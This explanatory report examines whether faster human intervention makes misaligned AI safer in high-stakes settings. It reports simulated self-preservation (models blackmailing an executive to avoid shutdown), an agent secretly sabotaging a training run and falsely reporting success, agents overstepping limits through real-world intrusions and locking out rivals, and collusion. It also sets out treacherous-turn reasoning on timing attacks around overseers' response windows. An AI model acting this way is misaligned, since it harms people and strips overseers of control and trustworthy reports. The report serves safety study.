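# Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and whether faster human intervention reduces the risk

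## The question and the terms it uses

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it acts on aims or reasoning that its developers and users would reject if they fully understood them. In some settings, a single such action can do severe, irreparable harm, so it matters a good deal whether a person can intervene before the harm is complete. This report asks whether faster human intervention would make such systems safer. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised essentially this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960.

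### Wiener's argument

Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He was arguing against the comfortable belief that people can always interrupt machines because people make them.

His argument starts with the speed of machines. Over a limited range of tasks, they act far faster and more precisely than people, and they do not need to be more intelligent than people in general to do so. The checkers programs of the time could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

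Wiener then moved from speed to understanding. He granted that people can perhaps comprehend any machine they build "sooner or later", but if the machine finishes its task before a person can work out what it is doing, the person's criticism may be correct and still come too late to matter. His example is a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has run into a wall. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to react covers about 42 metres before touching the brake, even if the brake works perfectly.

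The last step in Wiener's argument is that being able to change the machine's course is not enough to avert a disaster, because people may not know that they need to act. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because they can no longer sense the position of their body. If a machine handles incoming data faster than its makers can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

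Two more of his examples cover longer time scales. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. If he had needed to search the master's books for the charm that stops it, he might have drowned first. In the other, the owner of a bottle factory sets it to maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The driver had seconds to act before it was too late, while the factory owner had half a year. The boy could see the water rising but did not know how to stop it, whereas the factory owner could have stopped the line on any morning but did not know that he should.

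Wiener's main remedy was to get a machine's purpose right, rather than to intervene faster. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he concluded, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it." He gave intervention a larger role in a later book, *God and Golem, Inc.* He wrote there that people usually reach their goals by checking their progress, so that they can turn back in time, and that he would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car without a handle for taking over. But he thought fail-safe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, had very little value against a danger that nobody had yet recognised.

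Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, rejected the alarm in *Science* that September. In a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that its apparent intentions are those of its programmer. This does not answer the argument about timing, because the bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he set it to do. Samuel's description also fits present systems badly. Modern AI models learn from examples instead of following hand-written instructions, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a programmer has not specified their behaviour in advance in the way Samuel had in mind.

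### Misalignment, mistakes and misuse

An AI system that keeps a small firm's accounts might pay a supplier twice because a blurred scan resembled two invoices, which would be an honest mistake. If the owner tells it to invent invoices for a loan application and it complies, that is misuse, because the bad intent is the owner's. If the books do not balance at the end of the month and the system deletes the entries that show the gap so that its task will register as complete, that is misalignment, because neither the owner nor the developer would accept the deletion if they understood the reason for it.

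Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish misuse, mistakes and misalignment in much the same way. Their example of misuse is a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Misalignment requires that the system "knowingly" cause harm against the developer's intent, for example by giving confident answers that it knows are wrong but that pass human checking. They define "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias that a model has picked up in training.

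Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines misalignment in its August 2026 risk report, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A computation inside a model is misaligned if "a reasonable person with full understanding of the situation" would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how its models should behave), and if it could plausibly influence the model's output. The definition therefore covers a model that schemes while its output looks harmless. But it does not provide a way to detect such a model, because full understanding may require tools for reading a model's inner workings that do not yet exist.

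Mowshowitz likes the definition but has reservations. Breaking a rule is sometimes justified, so he would count a computation as misaligned only if the reasonable person still found it unacceptable on reflection. He also reports an objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that an AI can create a misaligned system by carelessly launching other AIs, without being misaligned itself. The essay *When Is Misalignment Just a Bug* starts from a wider notion of misalignment, in which a system is aligned if it reliably does what the people it works for actually intend. Read strictly, that would make a well-meaning system that makes mistakes misaligned. The narrower sense is more useful for thinking about intervention, because a misaligned system may have a reason to hide what it is doing, unlike one that merely makes mistakes.

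An overseer watching events unfold will often be unable to tell a deliberate act from a mistake. In simulations that Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran with leading models, some agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. A deliberate mislabelling looks the same as an accidental one, at least until someone investigates, which takes time.

### High and low stakes

In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can do severe harm that later correction cannot repair. A system that sets the dose on a hospital infusion pump works in such a setting, because one wrong dose can kill. In a low-stakes setting, such as song recommendation, no small number of decisions matters much. A bad recommendation wastes three minutes of a listener's time, and the developer can collect complaints and adjust the system long before the bad recommendations add up to significant harm.

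"High-stakes" describes the setting rather than the AI system. An agent that deletes the wrong folder does little damage if there is a recent backup, but a great deal if it has deleted the only copy. Wiener gave the extreme example of a machine built to fight a nuclear war. Engineers could never train it on real experience, because enough experience to teach it would probably have wiped out humanity already. Today's high-stakes settings range from healthcare to critical infrastructure. According to Bengio and colleagues, current techniques reduce the failure rates of AI systems, but not to the level that many such settings require.

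His bottle factory shows how a low-stakes setting can go wrong. No single bottle matters, and the owner has thousands of chances to change course, but he is ruined because he doesn't learn of the error for six months. Whether a setting is low-stakes therefore depends partly on how soon somebody discovers and corrects errors. A more formal definition can express this as a limit on the damage possible before retraining.

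Anthropic's risk report uses "high-stakes" more narrowly, for misalignment that contributes to one of a short list of routes to catastrophe. The LessWrong post *Making Sense of the Misalignment Risk Model in the Anthropic* report (2026) quotes the central scenario, in which a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of AI safety research. Mowshowitz would prefer a more general term. The infusion pump example suggests why, since the patient dies even though the example is on nobody's list of routes to catastrophe.

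### Overseers, response delay and time to harm

An overseer is a person or team with both the task and the power to watch an AI system and stop or correct it. The legal paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly ties meaningful oversight to monitoring in real time and overriding where necessary. Human intervention is anything a person does to stop, block, undo or correct the system's conduct, much as a bank clerk may freeze a stolen card, refuse a suspicious transfer or reverse a payment.

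Any intervention takes time. Suppose a washing-machine hose splits at nine o'clock. The resident hears dripping at ten past, spends two minutes wondering whether it is only rain, and needs another three to find the stopcock and close it. The response delay runs from the start of the harmful event until the intervention takes effect:

response delay = noticing + deciding + taking effect = 10 + 2 + 3 = 15 minutes

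The time to harm starts at the same moment and ends when nobody can any longer prevent or undo the damage. A resident who stops the water after fifteen minutes saves the ceiling of the flat below if the water takes half an hour to ruin it, but not if it takes five minutes. In the second case, cutting the delay to ten minutes still wouldn't save the ceiling, though it might reduce the damage to the carpet.

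Both clocks start when the conduct starts, not when the alarm is raised. Wiener's factory owner took half a year just to notice the problem, while Wiener's apprentice noticed at once but could not make the stop take effect. For some acts the time to harm is close to zero. Once a system has e-mailed a confidential customer list to a stranger, no later command can bring the list back, and *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may fail for such irreversible acts.

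### What an AI agent can do in late 2026

Most of the systems that raise the problem today are AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans, adapts during multi-step tasks, and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". It may create files, take actions on the web or hand tasks to other agents. A language model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write the next command. This loop can run for hours without anyone watching.

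An agent's reach depends on what its operator has connected it to, such as a command line, a company's code, a mailbox or a payment account. As of late 2026, the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February of that year, Bengio and colleagues put the length of task that agents could complete reliably at about half an hour. Both figures measure human working time, not the agent's running time, and "often" is a weaker standard than "reliably". An operator can also run many copies of one model at once. If a firm ran a thousand copies, each taking one action every ten seconds, they could take 90,000 actions during a fifteen-minute response delay.

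Bengio and colleagues conclude that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. A person could approve every step, but *Regulating AI Agents* notes that close oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work by itself. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that staff at the companies building the most advanced models review only a small part of what agents do, usually after other AI agents have checked it. Shah and colleagues expect that people alone cannot supervise sufficiently powerful systems working at machine scale and speed, and they plan to use AI in the oversight.

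### Stopping an act and correcting a model

People who call for "faster intervention" in AI may mean stopping a system sooner, to limit the harm it is doing, or correcting it sooner, so that it behaves better in future. Official definitions of control mention both. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes control as the ability to oversee an AI system and "adjust or halt its behaviour". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model".

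To stop a harmful act under way, an overseer ends the agent's process, withdraws its passwords or cuts its network connection. This doesn't change the model, so other running copies, or a new copy given the same task, may do the same thing. Correcting the model means changing it so that it no longer acts that way. The developer works out what happened, gathers examples, retrains the model, tests the result and replaces the copies in use. Meanwhile, the old version may continue to make decisions. The retraining delay, usually written *k*, is the number of decisions it makes after a bad one before retraining can change its behaviour.

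Quick correction may be enough in a low-stakes setting, where the errors made in the meantime do little harm. In a high-stakes setting, it may help prevent a second disastrous act, but it comes too late to prevent the first. Stopping the model can interrupt the first act before it is complete, but unless someone also corrects the model, the overseer will have to be just as quick next time.

A developer who takes too long to correct one misaligned model may also end up with several to correct. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes a "misalignment cycle" in which agents build their successors and pass their misalignment on to them, with each generation more capable than the last. Correcting a model too hastily carries a different risk. Shah and colleagues caution that if developers train a model against the monitor that watches it, the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead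 of giving it up, and the next overseer would then take longer to notice it.

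## Why misaligned AI is dangerous when a few decisions matter greatly

There are five arguments for why misalignment is much more dangerous in a high-stakes setting than in a low-stakes one. They rest on different assumptions, so a reader can accept some and reject others. They also imply different things about how much a faster human response would help.

### Good averages and rare disasters

Training adjusts a model to raise its average score across many examples, and testing measures how often it fails on a sample of tasks. In a high-stakes setting, however, most of the expected harm may come from a few cases that the sample does not contain. A good average record is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to use there.

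Suppose a model makes a disastrous decision once in every million. A tester who tries 10,000 cases has about a 99% chance of seeing no disasters (0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.99), but customers who rely on the model for ten million decisions should expect about ten. If a tester sees no failures in *n* independent trials, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate with that confidence therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble real use.

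Published tests of agents' conduct are far smaller. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put twelve models through a simulated job in which an agent could secretly sabotage its employer's research. Ten of the models never did so in 20 runs each. For each of these ten, that result is still compatible with a sabotage rate of up to about 14%.

Larger records exist, but failure rates depend heavily on the circumstances. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic searched for similar cases by scanning about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and having Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no others as serious, which makes the rate about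 one in 120 million transcripts.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a very different figure. It set Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The two rates are compatible because the 481 million transcripts came from many kinds of work, much of which presumably gave a model no occasion to attack anyone. An average over all of them is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves when it does have the occasion.

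A model can behave better on average and still be more dangerous, because a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong. Claude Mythos Preview did better on Anthropic's alignment tests than any earlier Claude model, yet Anthropic judged its overall risk to be higher.

Testers can search for rare failures instead of sampling at random, as Lynch and colleagues did. They invented situations in which a failure would be harmful, ran them with Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays out a scenario around another, and revised the scenarios that looked promising. This method can find failures that millions of ordinary trials might miss. But we can infer little from the resulting rates about how often a failure would occur in real use, and a low rate may only mean that the researchers had not found the version of the scenario that would make that particular model fail. A deliberate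 search is therefore much better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling one out.

Some rare failures can unfold slowly enough for people to interrupt them. If an agent takes an hour to delete a company's backups, someone who stops it after ten minutes saves most of them. Quick retraining still comes too late to prevent the first disaster.

### Failures that leave no second try

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by watching it fail and then fixing it. This works only if someone can still fix it after the failure. When a failure would leave nobody able to do that, the safeguards have to work the first time.

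The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this reasoning in a 2024 essay, *On "First Critical Tries" in AI Alignment*. He ties the "first critical try" to the first point, if there ever is one, at which AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could disempower all of humanity if they tried. Until then, people can survive a failed attempt and learn from it, but afterward their safety depends on the systems not trying to disempower them. A single AI might have such an advantage, or several might have it if they could coordinate. Carlsmith also describes cases in which many systems seek power separately and together cause people to lose control.

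Carlsmith does not think that a first critical try has to happen. He thinks it is plausible that no single system will ever be in a position to take over the world, and that this is worth working towards. If superhuman agents come to work throughout the economy, he thinks it will be harder to keep large groups of AIs out of that position than a single system.

The argument allows that engineers can study weaker systems for years and learn from every failure. The main question is whether those lessons carry over to more capable systems, since a weaker system never had the option of misbehaving successfully. Similarly, a bank can learn a great deal about a clerk who handles small sums without having seen how the clerk behaves alone in the vault.

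Whether a second try is possible also depends on who would be trying again. A patient killed by a wrong dose gets no second chance, but the hospital can withdraw the pump from every other ward that afternoon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this kind of distinction at the scale of civilisation. Anyone who argues that AI could cause human extinction has to explain how a disaster would start, how the harm would spread, why intervention would fail, and why the survivors could not recover, with separate evidence for each step.

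Important institutions also have many checks. A large payment may need two signatures, clearance by a fraud filter and a bank's approval. If a harmful act has to get past four independent checks, and each misses one case in ten, only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. For a single bad act inside a well-run organisation, this is a serious objection, but it assumes that the checks fail independently. If something defeats all four at once in one case out of a hundred, perhaps because the agent has administrator access to the system that runs them, slightly more than one attempt in a hundred succeeds. That is about a hundred times the rate with independent checks.

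When a failure cannot be undone, responding a minute too late prevents no more of the harm than responding a year too late. If the harm would occur faster than overseers could possibly respond, their effort is better spent on checking the AI's actions before it takes them.

### Behaving well until correction is impossible

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI with aims that its developers would reject cooperates while it is weak, because it understands that they would otherwise correct it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough to prevent this, it acts on its real aims without warning. Bostrom was answering a proposal to keep a new AI in a closed test environment and release it only if it behaved well. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI with bad aims would behave well in order to be released.

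Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model passes a certain test 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only half the time, a pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 2.6%. But if a misaligned model would recognise the test and pass as often as an aligned one, the estimate stays at 5%, however many such tests the model passes.

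Bostrom's argument depends on several assumptions about the system. It must have a lasting aim and care enough about the future to give up smaller gains now. It must know a good deal about its overseers and what they can see. It must keep its aim through training that might change it, without revealing that aim to people who read its written reasoning. It must also judge correctly when it can no longer be stopped. A system that fails to meet any of these conditions may never make the treacherous turn, or may make it clumsily and too early.

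In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) suggested that training might produce such a system by a route that begins with ordinary cheating. A model might flatter the people who grade it, rig the tests of its code, or falsify logs to hide an error. If graders catch and penalise this, the model may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat only where nobody will catch it. Both lessons would avoid the penalty, so a fall in observed cheating could be good news or bad. Christiano thought it very unclear which lesson training would produce. He did not expect models to progress steadily from small deceptions to large ones, because any half-measure that people detect is a mistake for the model. He nevertheless thought that, if the problem was real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance.

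The timing follows from a comparison of risks. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *G* what the system gains by succeeding, and *L* what it loses if overseers catch and correct it. An attempt is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

If being caught would be nine times as bad for the system as success would be good, the system waits until it has a 90% chance of success. Until then observers see nothing, even if *p* has been rising for years. Mowshowitz similarly argues that people who get only one chance at something usually hold back until they are cornered, are about to lose the option of waiting, or have overwhelming evidence that they will succeed. He expects that capable models may likewise start using a strategy well after they first become able to.

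Faster intervention lowers *p*, the probability that an attempt succeeds, so it can deter a misaligned system from trying, but it does not change the system's aim. The overseers' average response time also matters little if the system can choose when to act. If they respond within two minutes by day and within six hours at night, the system can act at night and have up to six hours. If some harmful act takes only seconds, the system can choose that act, and no human response will be fast enough at any time of day.

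### What agents did in simulations

The best-known evidence that models might act against their overseers comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in June 2025. They tested sixteen models from several developers. Each model played an e-mail agent at a fictional company and could read and send messages without human approval. In one scenario, the agent learned from the e-mails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

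In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen to survive, and the agent could cancel the automatic alert to emergency services. Most of the models were willing to cancel it.

The main criticism is that the researchers contrived the scenario. They deliberately closed off the harmless options, and they acknowledged that they placed the affair and the shutdown so close together that the model might have taken blackmail as the obvious next step in the story. They also knew of no such case in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI criticized research on AI scheming more broadly, comparing it to the 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in their subjects.

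One result suggests that the blackmail was more than play-acting. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. A model's stated beliefs are imperfect evidence of its actual beliefs, but this pattern is what we would expect from Bostrom's argument. However, the models in the simulations did not wait for a better opportunity. They sent their threats at once, in writing, from an account that the company controlled.

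Later models do better on the original scenarios, and Lynch and colleagues note in their 2026 follow-up that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. But they found new failures when they wrote new scenarios. In the clearest one, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at a fictional version of Google DeepMind. The team planned to alter a model, and Gemini thought the change would leave that model unable to report that it withdrew consent. Gemini objected twice, and the project lead restricted its posting rights and told it the decision was final.

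Gemini then reasoned that cancelling the training run would alert the team, who would restart it, so it had to "intervene subtly". It found that the software would load a file from temporary storage without checking it, and planted a file of zeros there. The run continued for three hours and made none of the intended changes. Gemini reported that the run had completed successfully. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked, before release, whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary had left anything out.

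Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Among the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 acted secretly, and it did so once. These models interfered openly much more often. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, blocked or changed the work in 13 of 20 runs but told the team. Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so the suspicion made little visible difference.

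This is closer than the blackmail to what Bostrom described, because the agent acted secretly after reasoning that people could reverse anything it did openly. It also bears on his assumption about lasting aims. The agent began the session with no memory of the dispute and recovered its earlier objections by reading old messages, so an aim can outlast a session if a record of it survives. But the agent confessed when asked, which a system with a real long-term plan would be very unlikely to do. The person who caught it asked direct questions at least three hours after the sabotage, which was not especially fast but was before the team had released the model.

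### How well present models can hide a plan

A treacherous turn requires considerable skill at concealment, which current models do not seem to have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, the models did badly in tests at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only on selected occasions. He thinks the report's claim is probably true for now.

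Mowshowitz questions how anyone would know whether a model is good at concealment. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests, and such a model might recognise a test and perform badly on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 acknowledges that the model is often aware that it is being evaluated and does not always say so. Anthropic also lists as limitations that models may be better at covert action than it believes, and that their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they grow. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had already missed conduct that was not hidden. It discovered three intrusions into real websites only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review about 141,000 test runs.

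The objection is therefore a good reason to think that a successful treacherous turn is unlikely this year. It is a much weaker reason to think so about later models, and there will be no obvious sign when it stops applying, because a model that had become good at hiding its misalignment would produce the same clean record as an aligned one.

### Harm without hostility

An agent can do great harm without plotting against anyone. People give agents goals that leave out most of what they care about. Somebody who asks for new shoes, for example, may not mention that the agent should stay within a budget. Extra access, more computing power and the removal of obstacles are also useful for almost any goal. An agent that pursues its task persistently enough, and gives too little weight to everything else, may therefore cause serious damage while pursuing a harmless goal. Sienicki and Sienicki note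 that whether a system seeks such means depends on how it works and what constrains it, so a capable AI will not necessarily seek power or resist being stopped.

Of these arguments, this one has the best support from real incidents. In the security tests that led to the four intrusions, the testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It wrote repeatedly that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Anthropic attributes such cases partly to recklessness, which it describes as a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

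An agent working for an individual can behave the same way. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

An AI can cause this kind of harm even when it has good intentions. In one of the 2026 simulations, GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a company founder who was misleading his investors. It passed private information from his files to a lawyer. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but it later wrote to the investors while he was away. Its motive was ethical, but if it had been wrong about the fraud, nobody could have recalled the messages.

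Agents can also treat one another as obstacles. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 agents in a shared workspace had repeatedly shut down rival agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on such conflicts, based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. The researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, but did not mention the other copies. They ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

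Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. None had been instructed to harm anyone. Most episodes with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, which is much better in many respects, but Mythos-class models often succeeded in locking the others out before making peace. An overseer who looked only at the final state might have seen three cooperative agents and an apology, and missed the earlier lockouts.

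Some of the recorded harm is clearly error rather than misalignment, but error does not explain all of it. If Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation, uploading the package looks like an honest mistake about the facts. The Mythos 5 system card describes the model reporting that a software release was healthy without properly verifying it, which a careless engineer might also do. But carelessness does not explain another case in the card, in which the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

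The PyPI case falls between the two. Anthropic counts it as misalignment because the model tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that would have got in the way of the task. According to the system card, measurements of the model's internal activity also indicate that, when it takes reckless or destructive actions for a user's goal, it is aware that they are transgressive. This makes honest error a less likely explanation, though it does not settle any particular incident. The objection is strong against people who treat every accident as a sign of hidden aims, but weaker against the argument about narrow goals, since the owner of a ruined server loses the same data whether or not the error was honest. Mowshowitz goes further and criticises Anthropic for concentrating on intentional harm, when the harm in the events that led to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was mostly incidental.

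Faster intervention can help most when an agent is reckless. Such an agent doesn't wait until fewer people are watching, and it often acts in plain view, so someone who steps in early can limit the damage. But the agent may treat a person who interrupts its task as another obstacle. If it has written a script that restarts its work every few seconds, it can undo a stop faster than a person can repeat it.

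### Copies that fail together

Unlike a thousand employees, a thousand copies of one AI model all have the same habits and scruples. If copies tend to act alike in similar situations, a situation that leads one copy to make a bad decision is likely to lead many others to make it at the same time.

Suppose each of a thousand copies of an AI has a 1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail each day and hardly ever more than twenty, so a team that can handle twenty incidents will cope. If the copies share every fault and meet the same conditions, all thousand fail together on one day in a hundred, and none fail on the other days. The average is ten failures a day in both cases. In the second case, a team that planned for the average, with capacity for twenty incidents, would have nothing to do for months and then face fifty times as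 many as it could handle.

Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents show how alike agents can behave. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all decided to check the queue about 30 times a second. This made some sense for each agent, but their combined requests made the system almost useless. In one run, it accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

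However, similar agents do not necessarily work together. The three agents that sabotaged each other over the programming language were copies of one model. A shared fault can cause many failures at once without any conspiracy, which is why Carlsmith treats separate but simultaneous power-seeking as a danger of its own. Agents can also cooperate without being asked to. In a pricing game, groups of three to eight agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

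Shared faults also make multiple checks less protective, because four reviewers built on one model may be little better than one. Christiano expects other AI systems to do most of the detecting and correcting of bad behaviour by AI. Some of this has already happened, as Mowshowitz infers from the risk report that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews.

Lynch and colleagues collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help run a political surveillance system. They asked other models to judge whether Sonnet had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no, but the researchers told the judges that a "no" would be used in training to discourage such refusals in future models. Five Claude models gave the wrong answer in 62% to 86% of 90 attempts each, while four models from other developers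 did so in 1% to 14%.

When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that "yes" became the answer that would discourage refusals, Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 86% to 17%. Stricter instructions brought its rate down to 7%, largely because it then declined to answer. The comparison between developers needs some caution, because the researchers chose subjects on which Claude models hold strong views, and other models may have blind spots of their own. Still, it suggests that a reviewer from a different model family may catch problems that one from the same family would excuse.

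Variety among AI agents is also the best reply to the argument as a whole. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly than those in its experiments, because they will have different instructions and histories and will not all be Claude models. This variety helps less if many organisations rely on the same few models for the same critical work.

If many copies fail at once, an overseer who can stop one agent in a minute needs more than sixteen hours to stop a thousand of them one at a time. A single control that halts every copy therefore helps more than a faster way to stop each one. But because the copies are alike, the first failure anyone notices is a warning about all the others, and an overseer who acts on it can halt copies that have not yet failed.

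## How delay turns into damage

When a developer is slow to correct a faulty model, the damage depends on how many decisions the model makes in the meantime and how much harm each one can do. The calculation is different when an overseer is slow to stop a harmful act, because the damage then depends on how the harm grows from one minute to the next.

### A measure of low stakes

Paul Christiano gave "low stakes" a formal definition in 2021, using three quantities:

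- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that any one decision can cost.
- *k* is the retraining delay, counted in decisions.
- *T* is the total number of decisions the AI makes.

ρ is the largest difference in outcome between the best and worst choices the AI could make at a single moment, assuming every later decision is aligned. It therefore counts only the harm that good behaviour afterwards could not repair.

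Christiano's goal is for the AI's total performance to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a fixed multiple of ρ*k*√*T*, written O(ρ*k*√*T*). He regarded this limit as meaningful only when ρ*k* is small compared with everything at stake, because ρ*k* is the most damage a faulty model can do before retraining corrects it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers at AISI use the same test for whether stakes are low.

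Take a system in which one decision can cost at most 0.001% of everything at stake, and which makes 10,000 decisions before retraining can change its behaviour:

ρ*k* = 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.1, or 10%

If the developer cuts *k* to 1,000, the figure falls to 1%. But if a single decision can lose everything, ρ is 100%, and ρ*k* can't fall below 100% because *k* is at least 1. Faster retraining therefore can't make such a setting low-stakes.

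A developer can also reduce ρ, as Buhl and colleagues do in their design for a hypothetical AI research agent. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They also retrain the model every *k* steps, but this is adequate only because the isolation limits what the agent can do between updates.

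### Where the square root comes from

The √*T* comes from online learning, the mathematics of learners that repeatedly act, see the result and adjust. Its usual measure of performance is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight.

The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows that a simple method, gradient descent, keeps regret roughly proportional to √*T*. After each decision, the learner works out which small change to its settings would have reduced the cost fastest, and moves a little way in that direction. Let *D* be the greatest distance between any two possible settings, *G* the steepest slope of the cost, and η the size of each step. If η stays fixed, the textbook's proof simplifies to

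regret ≤ ½ (*D*²/η + η*G*²*T*)

The first term is the regret from learning slowly, which falls as the step size η grows, and the second is the regret from overreacting to each new case, which rises with η. The two are equal when η = *D*/(*G*√*T*), and total regret is then at most *DG*√*T*. In the worst case, no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If a learner makes a hundred times as many decisions, the bound on its total regret is therefore only ten times as large, and the bound on its average regret per decision falls to a tenth.

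Christiano applied this to an AI whose decisions affect the future. He started with a history in which every decision is aligned, then replaced the aligned decisions with the AI's actual ones, one at a time, from the beginning. Each replacement makes the outcome worse by some amount, and these losses add up to the total shortfall. If developers can train the AI on these losses, they can apply the regret bound to the total.

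This also explains why a developer in a low-stakes setting doesn't have to foresee every situation. When circumstances change, the model may do badly until it learns from the new cases. The developer only has to be able to tolerate the mistakes the model makes in the meantime.

The formula limits cumulative losses, and that limit can exceed ρ*k*. In the example where ρ*k* is 10%, √*T* reaches 100 after 10,000 decisions. Even with a multiple of one, the limit is then ten times everything at stake, so it guarantees nothing. The formula becomes informative when the system keeps producing value, as a translation service does, because the value grows in proportion to *T* and the losses grow only with √*T*. For a fixed stock, such as the only copy of an archive, ρ*k* is more useful, though it covers only one delay.

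### How much a shorter retraining delay gains

Christiano's bound is proportional to *k*, which makes it looser than necessary for long delays. In his notation, the best achievable rate for a fixed delay is proportional to √(*kT*) instead of *k*√*T*. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) traces this rate to work from 2002.

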